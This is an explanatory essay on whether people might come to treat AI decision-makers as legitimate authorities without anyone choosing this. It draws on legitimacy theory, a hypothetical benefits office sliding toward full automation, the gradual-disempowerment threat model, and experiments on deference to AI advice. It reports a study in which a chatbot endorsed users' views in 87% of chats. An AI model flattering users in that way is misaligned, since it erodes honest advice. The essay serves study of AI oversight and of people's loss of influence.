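# Could Deference to AI Decision-Makers Come to Feel Legitimate Before Anyone Chose It?

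## What would it mean for AI authority to feel legitimate before anyone chose it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now settle many questions that clerks, editors and managers used to settle. They rank what people see online, filter job applicants and sort claims for payment. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) says that such systems "already govern" and cites a 2020 review of AI use across 142 departments, agencies and subagencies of the United States government. Some of these systems only advise, while others are AI decision-makers, meaning that their output settles a matter unless someone steps in.

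Some of these powers rest on a vote, a law or a contract. An authorising decision is an identifiable act of that kind by people entitled to perform it. But people might also come to treat an AI decision-maker as having a right to decide when no one had made such a decision, or when they had no part in making it. They would obey it and think they ought to, much as most people think they ought to obey a judge. How likely this is depends on evidence. The idea itself also needs clarifying, because "legitimate" has at least two senses, an authority can be legitimate in one but not the other, and people often obey for reasons unrelated to either.

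### Deference, authority and the right to rule

Deference is letting another's judgment replace one's own on a question. A driver defers to her navigation app when she expected to go straight but turns left because the app shows a left turn. She does not think the app has any right to direct her, and she would feel no guilt about ignoring it.

Authority involves a claim to obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) illustrates the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority with a teacher who sets homework. She expects her instruction to give students a reason to do the work that replaces the reasons they would otherwise have weighed. When enough people go along with such a claim, philosophers call the authority effective, or *de facto*, whether or not the claim is justified.

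Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed. This belief can be mistaken. For example, drivers at the scene of a road accident may follow the signals of a passer-by in a reflective jacket because they take him for a police officer and think he has the right to direct them.

Rightful authority is authority that is justified, whether or not people believe it is. Suppose a town lifeguard orders swimmers out of the water because of a current they cannot see, and some grumble that she has no right to order them around. If her authority is justified, their grumbling does not change that. Philosophers disagree about what justifies authority, and consent is only one candidate.

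A clerk can copy out a program's answers all day, from habit or lack of time, without believing that the program has any right to decide. A high rate of agreement with a machine therefore shows at most that people defer to it, not that they consider its authority legitimate.

### Weber's definition and Beetham's objection

Most social scientists who write about legitimacy start from the German sociologist Max Weber, who asked early in the twentieth century why people follow orders. Fear, habit and calculation explain some obedience, but Weber thought them too unreliable to sustain a lasting system of rule. He thought the people who obey must also believe that the claim to rule is valid. On his definition, a system of rule is legitimate if the people in it believe it is. They may believe this because the system is old, because they have faith in a remarkable leader, or because they trust the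 legality of the rules.

Weber qualified this at once, in a passage that Eyal and Fu (2025) quote in *The Work of Legitimacy*. He noted that people may fake loyalty for gain, or submit out of weakness because they see no acceptable alternative. The second is close to resignation, going along with an arrangement one disapproves of because objecting seems useless. To an outside observer, resignation looks just like belief. Eyal and Fu conclude that private belief is too flimsy to explain why a system of rule lasts, since the same person may obey from conviction one day and opportunism the next. They build on the sociologist Szelenyi's reading of Weber, in which the belief that counts is mostly that of the staff, the officials who pass commands down to everyone else. If that reading is right, an AI system that replaces officials also removes the people whose belief mattered most.

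Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, goes further and calls Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". Beetham argues that if legitimacy is only belief, then whoever is best at producing the belief is legitimate, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their public relations weren't good enough. Beetham allows that a careful follower of Weber could reply by studying the grounds people have for their beliefs, but thinks the definition would still get the relation between belief and legitimacy backwards. On Beetham's view, power is legitimate because it fits the beliefs and values of the society around it, and an observer can check the fit from public evidence without asking anyone whether they find the power legitimate.

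Beetham's example is the British electoral system. By 1991 its results had drifted away from the parties' shares of the vote, in a country that thought elections should represent the voters. The system had lost some of its legitimacy before the public noticed, even though nobody's beliefs had changed.

In place of belief Beetham sets three tests, each of which power can pass to a greater or lesser degree:

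- **Legality.** The holder acquired the power, and uses it, according to established rules.
- **Justification by shared beliefs.** Rulers and ruled hold beliefs in common that support the rules: beliefs about where authority comes from, who is fit to exercise it and whose interest it should serve.
- **Acts of consent.** The ruled, or the most important among them, have done something that their society counts as agreeing, such as voting, swearing an oath or signing a contract.

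Motives do not matter for the last test. Someone who signs out of self-interest has still bound herself, and others can see that she has. Silence does not count, because Beetham largely rejects the old idea of "tacit consent". Whether filling in an AI system's online form counts as consent would depend on what the person's society takes that act to mean, and few societies have settled this.

Beetham measures power against the standards of the society in question, so his tests don't establish whether authority is rightful. In a country that sincerely thought machines the best judges, an AI judge could pass the second test even if the country were wrong. Beetham's legitimacy also differs from perceived legitimacy, though writers on AI sometimes confuse the two. Abiri, for example, cites Beetham for the view that legitimacy is a widespread belief among those subject to power, which is the view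 Beetham set out to refute. Surveys and experiments about AI mostly measure something closer to legitimacy in Weber's sense. Beetham's tests are a useful addition because they show how much supports the public's belief. An office that has full public confidence but is breaking its own rules will be in trouble once someone notices.

### Arrangements that nobody questions

People often never consider whether a power is justified, though both accounts suppose that at some point they do. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, reviewed a large literature on organisations and identified three forms of legitimacy. The pragmatic form rests on the audience's self-interest and the moral form on its approval. The cognitive form requires only that people find the arrangement comprehensible and take it for granted. In the extreme case, the sociologist Lynne Zucker wrote, "alternatives may be literally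 unthinkable" (quoted by Clegg in *The state, power, and agency*). Most adults, for example, plan around the seven-day week without having a view on whether it should have seven days.

This is hard to reconcile with any definition of legitimacy as a belief. A person who has never pictured a tax office without AI has no opinion on whether the AI has a right to assess her, because the question has not come up. If a pollster asked, she would probably say the arrangement was fine, but she would be forming that opinion as she spoke. "Feeling legitimate" has to cover both her and someone who has thought about the matter and decided in the AI's favour, though the two may behave quite differently if offered an alternative.

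*Legitimacy as a social process*, a review of the sociological research, finds that what people take for granted tends to rest on something that somebody earlier had to argue for.

### Personal approval and the acceptance of others

Weber noticed that people will go along with a social order they privately disagree with if they think most others accept it. In 1975, Sanford Dornbusch and W. Richard Scott drew two concepts from this. Propriety is a person's own view that an arrangement is right, while validity centers on the belief that everyone else treats it as binding. A shop assistant may think the dress code silly but still wear the tie, and be rather shocked when a colleague turns up without one. Support from superiors (authorization) and support from peers (endorsement) both strengthen the sense that a rule is binding.

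Morris Zelditch and Henry Walker spent years testing how much other people's acceptance of an arrangement matters when someone does not approve of it. *Legitimacy and the Support of Revolutionary Coalitions* (Walker, Rogers and colleagues, 1989) reports an experiment in which 88 male students solved puzzles in what they believed were teams of five. The four outer members could write to each other only through a central one. Half of the students then learned that the first correct answer would earn a bonus, which the central member was bound to win. After the first scored puzzle, each student received a proposal, apparently from a teammate, to open more channels, and could choose whether to second it. Among students who did not approve of the network, two thirds seconded the proposal when the experimenter had said nothing in the network's favour, compared with 37.5% when the experimenter had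 explained that the study required the network to stay as it was until the eighth puzzle.

A second experiment, with 80 women, used a fictitious ballot instead of the experimenter's word. Among those who did not approve of the network, 94% supported the change if they thought their teammates had voted against the network, compared with 71% if they thought their teammates had voted for it.

Only 31 people in each experiment withheld approval, only a few dollars were at stake, and the experimenter's message in the first study gave a reason for leaving things alone as well as an instruction. However, Walker, Thomas and Zelditch (1982), in *Legitimation, Endorsement and Compliance*, reported a similar result from an earlier experiment with 78 students. The apparent support of peers delayed or prevented about half of the changes that would otherwise have taken place.

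An arrangement can last even if few of the people under it like it, as long as each believes the others accept it. These people differ from those who are resigned to the arrangement, who feel stuck with it but have no sense of duty to it. They may also abandon it more readily. Haack, Schilke and Zucker (2020), in *Legitimacy Revisited*, argue that apparent collective approval can hide private disagreement, and that sudden change may begin when people find out what others really think. Their paper is theoretical, though it includes designs for experiments.

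### A benefits office in five stages

An imaginary public office that decides claims for housing support makes the distinctions easier to hold on to.

| Stage | What settles a claim | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The judgment of an official | Read the file and decide |
| 2 | The judgment of an official who has seen an AI recommendation | Read the file and the recommendation, and decide |
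| 3 | The AI's answer, unless an official changes it | Look over the answers and change some |
| 4 | The AI's answer | Hear appeals |
| 5 | The AI's answer, on appeal too | Run the system and answer the telephone |

From stage 3 onwards, the system is an AI decision-maker. The letter a claimant receives could look the same at every stage. A claimant at stage 4 may therefore think "the office" has a right to decide but have no opinion about the AI, because she does not know it is there.

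Suppose that the office arrives at stage 5. In what sense might nobody have chosen this?

There may have been *no authorising decision*. The office buys a tool that gives advice, and its rules still require officials to decide. As caseloads rise, officials accept the recommendation unread on busy days, then on most days, and a software update starts filling in the recommended answer in advance. The office has now reached stage 3 without the approval of any minister, manager or court. If staff then start sending contested cases back through the same system, it can reach stage 5 in the same way. On Beetham's tests, the office has a legality problem from the moment its officials stop deciding, although claimants who have never read the rules may be content.

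In another version, the responsible people *approved each step but never the whole*. A manager signed the contract for stage 2. A director's circular made the AI's answer the default. The legislature amended the housing act so that the AI could decide, and some years later a clause in a budget bill let it decide appeals too. Everyone involved compared the next stage with the one before. Each comparison may have been sensible, since the queue got shorter and the error rate fell, but nobody compared stage 5 with stage 1. A lawyer would find every step authorised, which makes this version much harder to object to than the drift that broke the office's own rules.

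Finally, someone may have chosen, but not the people affected. Suppose the legislature debates for a year and moves the office from stage 1 to stage 5 in a single act. The claimants are a small minority, some of them foreign residents without a vote, and the company that built the system chose the level of doubt at which it rejects a claim. On its own, this is the weakest of the three complaints, because almost everyone lives under laws that other people made, many of which were passed before they were born. The complaint is stronger when the people who choose are not accountable to the people affected. Abiri sees this situation in private platforms, which set rules for public speech that the public had no part in writing. An appeals body such as Meta's Oversight Board can make the company's use of its power less arbitrary, but it cannot justify the company having that power.

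In each version, the claimants might approve of the AI, assume that everyone else accepts it, never think about it, or have given up. The office would receive few appeals in any of these cases.

### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI, without a takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions have needed people. They think the second reason is easy to miss because nobody has seen institutions that didn't need people. Pay for labour has made up around 60% of the United States' national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of its spending. States need citizens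 to work, pay taxes and fight, and they need most citizens to comply without force. Police forces and armies consist of people who can refuse an order. A state that depends less on its citizens, as oil-funded "rentier" states do, has less need to listen to them.

AI could remove institutions' need for people's labour and taxes. A firm or government that hands work to cheaper and better AI gains an advantage over one that does not, so each handover makes sense to whoever makes it. As human labour matters less, so do wages, strikes and tax payments, and institutions have less reason to look after the people who once supplied them. Losing influence in one area then makes it harder to keep it in another. Firms that grow rich from automation can lobby for more of it, and citizens who live on state payments have less influence over the state that pays them. Elections could continue throughout.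 Kulveit and colleagues argue that the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, even if every AI system does what its operators ask. Their case rests on incentives and historical analogy. The closest it comes to an observed example is the rentier state, which can do without its people's taxes.

Of the things institutions need from people, willing compliance depends most directly on what people believe. Beetham argues that when people stop believing their rulers are entitled to rule, the rulers can still use rewards and threats, but coercion takes a lot of resources, people work badly under it, and a regime with no other defence can collapse very quickly. Poland's President Jaruzelski said in 1990 that the communist party had repeatedly tried economic reform and met public resistance each time, whereas a government with public confidence could ask for sacrifices.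 Refusing to recognise a power is therefore a form of influence. People have no reason to refuse an AI decision-maker recognition if they think it is entitled to decide, or if they have never asked whether it is. People who are resigned to it don't expect refusal to work. Gradual disempowerment therefore doesn't require anyone to feel that AI rule is right. Perceived legitimacy is one of several routes to it, though perhaps the one that would leave the fewest signs of trouble.

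That influence also has a limit. Beetham says the powerful can do without legitimacy when the quality of the work does not matter and workers are easily replaced, as under slavery and in early factories, or when rulers ask almost nothing of most of their subjects, as in many pre-modern states. A heavily automated state might come to resemble those pre-modern states. People's views of AI decision-makers would then matter most before that happens, while institutions still depend on human cooperation. The Shah of Iran lost the army's loyalty in 1979 during repeated mass protests, because the soldiers came from the same population as the protesters. In the benefits office at stage 3, officials can halt the work by refusing to pass answers they have not read, but by stage 5 no official handles claims, so none can halt the work this way.

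## Do people follow advice from machines more readily than advice from humans?

At stage 2 of the imaginary benefits office, officials still decide every claim, but they see an AI recommendation first. How soon the office slides to stage 3 depends partly on how much weight officials give that recommendation. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how much weight people give to advice, and more recently they have run hundreds of comparisons between human and machine advisers. On average, people slightly favour human advisers, but the results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any one situation.

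### Measuring the weight of advice

The standard experiment is called the judge-adviser system. A participant, the judge, makes an estimate, for example of a stranger's weight from a photograph. She then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise her own. The weight of advice is the distance she moves, as a share of the distance between her first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

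Suppose she first guesses 143 pounds, the adviser's figure is 163, and she settles on 152. She has moved 9 pounds out of a possible 20, so the weight of advice is 9/20 = 0.45. It would be 0 if she had stuck to 143 and 1 if she had adopted 163. A few people overshoot the advice, and researchers usually count them as 1. A few others move away from it and are usually counted as 0.

A judge who knows no more than her adviser should generally split the difference between their estimates, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice, according to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). One common explanation is that people overrate their own judgment.

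In a simple model, the weight of advice reflects how precise a person thinks an adviser is compared with herself. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, describe a decision-maker who averages her own view with the advice she receives, giving more weight to whichever she thinks is more precise. With one adviser, her final estimate is (first estimate + r × advice) / (1 + r), where r is the precision she attributes to the adviser divided by the precision she attributes to herself. The weight of advice is then r / (1 + r). If she thinks they are equally precise, r is 1 and the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0.45 implies that r is about 0.8, and a weight of 0.30 implies about 0.4.

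On this model, the weight of advice reflects how accurate a person thinks an adviser is. It measures deference on a single question, not whether she thinks the adviser has a right to be followed.

### Two founding experiments

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and showed that statistical formulas outperformed human judges, but the experts concerned were sceptical. Stories like this led many researchers to believe that people distrust algorithms, although for decades hardly anyone tested it.

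In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) looked for a cause of people's reluctance to rely on algorithms. In their first study, participants played an admissions officer and used application files to predict how well business students had done. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and learned the right answer after each one. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

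Participants who had watched the model were less likely to choose it. The result held in a second task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, and when the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions.

The model predicted better than the humans every time. Human errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of predictions, and 83% of them saw the model do better. They were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model err reduced people's confidence in it, but seeing a human make larger errors mostly left confidence in the human unchanged.

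Logg and colleagues point out that participants in this work who had no experience of either forecaster chose the model more often than the human. The work therefore shows something narrower than a general avoidance of algorithms, though many later papers cite it as proof of one.

Their own experiments kept the advice the same and changed only the label. In one, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. The estimate was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, so the researchers could honestly attribute it either to people or to an algorithm that did the averaging. The weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one.

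Participants also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to people's advice in tasks that look less suited to machines. The weights were 0.37 and 0.21 when they predicted the chart positions of pop songs, and 0.38 and 0.26 when they predicted whether one stranger would be attracted to another. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to forecast the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected participants to prefer human advice.

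Participants' preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. National security professionals who make forecasts regularly also relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Officials in a benefits office are probably more like these professionals than like the general public.

Logg's and Dietvorst's results are compatible. Logg's participants never found out whether the algorithm had been right, while Dietvorst's did and then turned against it. People may start with fairly high expectations of algorithms and lower them sharply when they see mistakes. If so, their trust depends heavily on whether mistakes come to light. A forecaster learns within days that a prediction was wrong, but an official who wrongly refuses a claim may never find out if the claimant doesn't come back.

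### What the experiments show on average

Three teams published meta-analyses in 2025, each pooling many experiments that compared how people respond to AI and to humans. They express each result as an effect size d, the difference between the two group averages in standard deviations. The value is negative when people preferred the human (algorithm aversion) and positive when they preferred the AI (algorithm appreciation).

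The three teams were Li, Lai and Wang (*From Tools to Agents*, 2025), Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (*Not all AI is created equal*, 2025), and Qin and colleagues (*AI aversion or appreciation?*, 2025). They drew on much the same literature, so their samples probably overlap, and their studies are not three independent tests.

| | Li and colleagues | Zehnle and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
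|---|---|---|---|
| Effects pooled | 287 | 440 | 442 |
| Participants | 119,358 | 76,142 | 82,078 |
| Average d | −0.15 | −0.21 | +0.27 where AI seems more capable and personal treatment unnecessary; −0.50 otherwise |
| Behaviour compared with attitudes | Less favourable to AI, once other factors are held constant | No clear difference | Appreciation weaker in behaviour |

An average of −0.15 is small. A randomly chosen person who had dealt with the AI would have responded more favourably than a randomly chosen person who had dealt with the human about 46% of the time.

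Whether the AI advises or acts makes a larger difference. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.335 lower for systems that act with little or no human involvement than for systems that only advise. Zehnle and colleagues report a similar pattern in their posted analysis, *Descriptive Statistics*. The average was −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for AI with limited autonomy.

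This is roughly the difference between stages 2 and 3 of the benefits office, and the finding suggests that people would object to an open proposal to move from one to the other. Their reluctance offers less protection against drift, because participants in these experiments knew which role the AI had, whereas an official who has slowly stopped reading the files may not notice that the role has changed. Experiments on binding public decisions test this reluctance more directly.

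Perceived ability also matters. In Li and colleagues' data, acceptance was 0.475 higher when participants thought the AI was more capable than a human at the task, although only 21 of the 287 effects came from such cases. Qin and colleagues argue that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than a human and the task does not seem to need attention to the individual. MIT Sloan cites predicting a product's sales and working out the period of a painting as examples from their work.

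The idea makes sense of much of the disagreement between earlier studies, but it has limits. Coders, not participants, rated how capable AI seemed and how personal each task was. Results also differed widely, even in the favourable category. An analysis in the paper's supplement that excludes eight outlying results gives an 80% prediction interval of −0.14 to 0.67 for that category, so a new experiment on such a task could still find a mild preference for humans.

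The answer also depends on who the human alternative is. In Zehnle and colleagues' posted analysis, the average was −0.27 when the alternative was an expert and 0.01 when it was not. This helps explain Logg's results, since her participants compared an algorithm with people like themselves. Claimants may feel differently about a machine depending on whether they would otherwise see an experienced caseworker or a temp.

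The teams' findings on robots conflict. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded far worse to robots than to any other type of AI, at −0.83, while Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for robots than for algorithms. The −0.83 figure rests on only 13 effects, so it may reflect the particulars of those few experiments more than how people generally respond to robots.

### Opinions and behaviour

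People can think well of an adviser and still ignore its advice, so it matters whether an experiment measured opinions or behavior. The three meta-analyses do not settle how large the gap is.

In a simple comparison, Li and colleagues found no reliable difference between attitudes and behaviour (averages of −0.12 and −0.17). When they held other features of the studies constant, acceptance was 0.266 lower in behaviour than in attitudes. Bonuses for accuracy raised acceptance considerably, so they may have hidden part of this gap in the simple comparison if experiments with bonuses were also more likely to measure behaviour. Qin and colleagues likewise found that appreciation was weaker in behaviour than in attitudes.

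Zehnle and colleagues found a slight difference in the opposite direction, with an average of −0.14 for measures of behaviour and −0.23 for the rest, but it could easily be chance. The teams also defined behaviour differently. Li and colleagues included intentions to use AI and counted 160 of their 287 effects as behavioural. Zehnle and colleagues' average of −0.14 comes from only 67 of their 440 effects.

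Zehnle and colleagues also report in their abstract that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic. If that is true, laboratory results overstate people's reluctance, but the comparisons in their posted analysis support the claim only weakly. Aversion was a little lower in studies that paid people for good decisions and a little higher in field settings (−0.25, against −0.21 elsewhere), but neither difference was statistically significant. Only 21 of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 effects, and 7 of the 287 that Li and colleagues pooled, came from real settings.

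### Is the reluctance fading?

Li and colleagues found that acceptance rose by 0.02 for each later year of publication. At that rate, the average aversion of 0.15 would reach zero in 7.5 years (0.15 / 0.02), though this figure has almost no value as a forecast.

One problem is that nobody followed the same people over time. The trend comes from comparing older papers with newer ones, which involved different systems, tasks and participants. A 2015 study might be about a statistical model for student admissions, and a 2023 study about a chatbot. If researchers became more interested in tasks where AI does well, acceptance would appear to rise even if no one had changed their mind.

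The two numbers should not be combined either. The −0.15 is an average over all the years in the data, not the level of acceptance in 2025. The 0.02 comes from a different calculation, which held 21 other features constant, including how capable the AI was and whether it advised or acted, both of which have been changing.

The rate is also uncertain. Its standard error is 0.009, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.038 a year. The same division gives four years at the high end of that interval and more than sixty at the low end.

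The change has not been steady. In Zehnle and colleagues' posted analysis, the averages were −0.33 before 2010, −0.47 in 2010–2014, −0.42 in 2015–2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. That looks more like one large shift than a gradual trend. A straight line through these averages would show movement toward zero before 2020, when there was none overall, and would understate the shift that followed. The studies they analysed end in 2023, too early to cover much of the period in which people have used capable chatbots every day.

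Even a correct forecast of the average would be of limited use, because the effects vary so widely. Li and colleagues estimate that about 93% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies, and the rest reflects chance in who took part. Individual effects ranged from −2.04 to 1.53, and a quarter of them were already above 0.26. The average could therefore be zero even if people strongly preferred AI for predicting sales and humans for sentencing. For social welfare, the benefits office's field, Zehnle and colleagues' average was −0.40, though from only 15 effects.

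Still, two teams found movement in the same direction, and Zehnle and colleagues' breakdown shows that it has gone furthest in people's judgments of how competent or effective AI is. In studies from 2020 onwards, those judgments averaged 0.02, level with humans, while feelings about AI averaged −0.17 and behavioural responses −0.19. People seem to have accepted that machines can do the work before becoming comfortable letting them do it.

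### Judging advice and having to act on it

In a meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people who had to decide whether to follow advice generally preferred a human adviser. People who only evaluated advice meant for someone else showed no significant preference. Decision-makers were also more open to AI when the matter felt remote, for instance because it had little personal relevance. In the summary's example, people are more likely to adopt a health plan that a human recommends, but they rate an AI's plan just as highly if they don't have to follow it.

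*When AI Gives Advice* (2025), a typical example of bystander research, reports two studies, with 210 participants in all, in which experts compared the most popular advice on Reddit with advice from language models. The experts ranked the models' advice higher overall and on effectiveness and warmth. These rankings don't show that someone with the problem would have followed the model's advice.

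Most citizens will never make a claim at a benefits office, so they are bystanders to its decisions. If the meta-analysis is right, a survey of the general public could find people content with AI decisions even though claimants would rather deal with a person. The public's contentment might well matter more politically, since claimants are few.

### Experiments with language models

Most of the pooled experiments represented the algorithm with a one-line description or a labelled number. A chatbot gives arguments for its advice, answers questions and adapts to the user. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested what difference these features make.

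The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how they would split the money with a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers told people truthfully whether they would be talking to a human or a machine. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

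People rated the AI far more highly than the human advisers. The effect sizes were 0.92 for trustworthiness and 0.91 for how convincing the advice was, which are among the larger effects in this literature. But average donations did not differ significantly between people who talked to the AI (£25.80), people who talked to a human (£28.30) and people who received no advice (£30.40).

Maier and colleagues think the explanation lies partly in what the AI recommended. When advisers of either kind suggested a sum, it averaged about £36. But when the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it moved towards the user's point of view, and it endorsed what the user was doing in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers.

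An adviser that mostly agrees with people can earn a great deal of trust without changing their decisions. In the formula, advice close to the first estimate leaves people little distance to move. High trust in chatbots is therefore weak evidence of deference to them. That trust could matter later if the same system began recommending things its users did not already want, but this experiment did not test that.

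The human advisers were also fairly weak competition for the AI. They were ordinary participants who wrote about 65 words per conversation, while the AI wrote 525. Only 64% of the people they advised believed their adviser was human, but the main results held when the researchers analyzed those people alone.

Maier and colleagues cite other incentivised experiments with mixed results. In one, advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a human or an AI. In another, which used economic games, people preferred human advice and behaved more generously after receiving it.

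*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveys experiments of this kind from 2020 to 2026 and finds neither general aversion nor general appreciation. People ignored useful systems in some settings and relied too heavily on poor ones in others. They also sometimes handed decisions to an AI to shift responsibility. An official with that motive would give a recommendation full weight even without believing it was accurate, which the simple model of averaging cannot represent.

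In a small forecasting experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri, 69 participants played a city manager and made forecasts about municipal tasks. They received numerical advice labelled as coming from an organisation's AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. When participants saw advice from both AI systems, they gave their own first judgment only about a third of the weight.

In some rounds, participants had to take an extra step to get the personal AI's advice. Some never tried, and others tried without success. The weight of advice excludes both groups because it is measured only for people who saw the advice. An AI's influence depends on how often people consult it as well as on how far they then move towards its advice. Suppose officials deciding how much claimants should receive consult a tool on half of their files and give its advice a weight of 0.4. Averaged over all files, the tool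 moves their figures a fifth of the way towards its own. A software update that displays the tool's figure on every file could double that influence, even if officials trusted the tool no more than before.

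## Does relying on AI advice turn the AI into an authority?

An official who sees an AI tool's figure on every file may adopt it thousands of times a year. This might remain just a habit, like following a navigation app. But she might also come to think that the tool is more reliable than her own judgment and that her reading of the file adds nothing. Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority when a person accepts its conclusions instead of weighing the evidence herself, as many patients do with a doctor's diagnosis. Thinking that the source has a right to decide is a further step, since a patient can accept a diagnosis without question and still refuse the operation.

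### Following wrong answers

One sign that people have stopped weighing the evidence is that they accept answers they could have recognized as wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested for this with seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

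In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone, and another 238 could choose to consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, shown next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It sounded confident either way. The researchers scripted the answers, so the model's own ability hardly mattered.

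People consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was right and 31.5% on which it was wrong. They were also more confident in their answers (77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone), although about half of the advice was wrong.

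Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, so that it replaces one's own reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands a task to a tool but keeps thinking about the problem, as an accountant does with a calculator.

The 80% figure probably overstates how much reasoning people gave up, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach without help. People working alone missed more than half of the puzzles, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have given the same answer anyway. A better measure is the fall in accuracy, which was 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles when the advice was wrong, including those on which people never opened the chat. If the whole drop came from the 52.8% on which they did, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528).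 That would mean that, on net, the chatbot turned a right answer into a wrong one on roughly a quarter of the puzzles where people consulted it and it was wrong.

Another experiment, with 450 people online, tried to reduce the effect. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for everyone else. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so it is unclear which helped. Even with both, when these participants asked for advice and it was wrong, they still followed it more than half the time, whereas Dietvorst's participants turned against a model after seeing its mistakes.

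In an experiment with 485 people, Shaw and Nave found that a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot. When people consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they rejected it and solved the puzzle themselves about 20% of the time across all three experiments, but only 6% of the time under the time limit. Officials who have a long queue and don't learn how their cases turned out are probably closer to the hurried group than to the group that received bonuses and feedback.

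Following advice does not show what someone thinks of its source. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgments by similar amounts after hearing from either. If that result holds up, people can be influenced by an AI they don't regard as an authority.

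### Does visible reasoning add to the effect?

Many chatbots show a running account of steps before they answer, which developers call a chain of thought. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argued in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (November 2026) that this display can help turn a tool into an authority. Their paper is a conceptual argument and reports no new experiment.

Lack and colleagues argue that a chain of thought encourages users to see the system as something that thinks, because it reads like a person working through a problem, with assumptions, second thoughts and a conclusion. They say this is not enough to make anyone defer. Other people think too, but one would not ask most of them to calculate a drug dose or interpret a contract. Users defer when they also believe that the system knows more than they do. AI has an advantage here because people have long regarded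 machines as precise and objective, and chatbots now also seem to understand what they are told.

Visible reasoning might be harmless if it helped users catch mistakes, but they often see only a summary or a label such as "analysing". Lack and colleagues also cite studies in which the displayed steps did not faithfully represent how the model reached its answer. They want developers and teachers to discourage people from asking models to explain themselves.

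Most of the evidence here comes from medicine, where researchers have studied other kinds of AI explanation. In one study, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". They set aside what they knew because the model's explanation contradicted it, which is very close to the definition of treating the model as an epistemic authority. Expertise seems to offer some protection. In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations written by a language model made lay people more likely to follow AI advice uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

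Shaw and Nave's results cannot show how much explanations matter, because their chatbot gave a short one with every answer. A direct test would give all participants the same answers and show the explanations only to a randomly chosen half.

### What people write to a chatbot

Laboratory puzzles differ greatly from the questions people ask a chatbot at home. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

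The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really her own, or act against her values. They call this possibility disempowerment potential. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so they mostly graded the potential and searched separately for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret.

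They also graded four conditions they expected to make harm more likely: emotional attachment to the AI, dependence on it, personal vulnerability, and authority projection. Authority projection means treating the AI as a source of superior or definitive guidance.

| Grade of authority projection | How the user treats the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or an equal | Disagrees freely |
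| Mild | Now and then as an authority on a particular subject | "you're the expert on this" |
| Moderate | Regularly as a better judge than herself | "you know better than me" |
| Severe | As a sovereign or divine authority | "I submit to your wisdom completely" |

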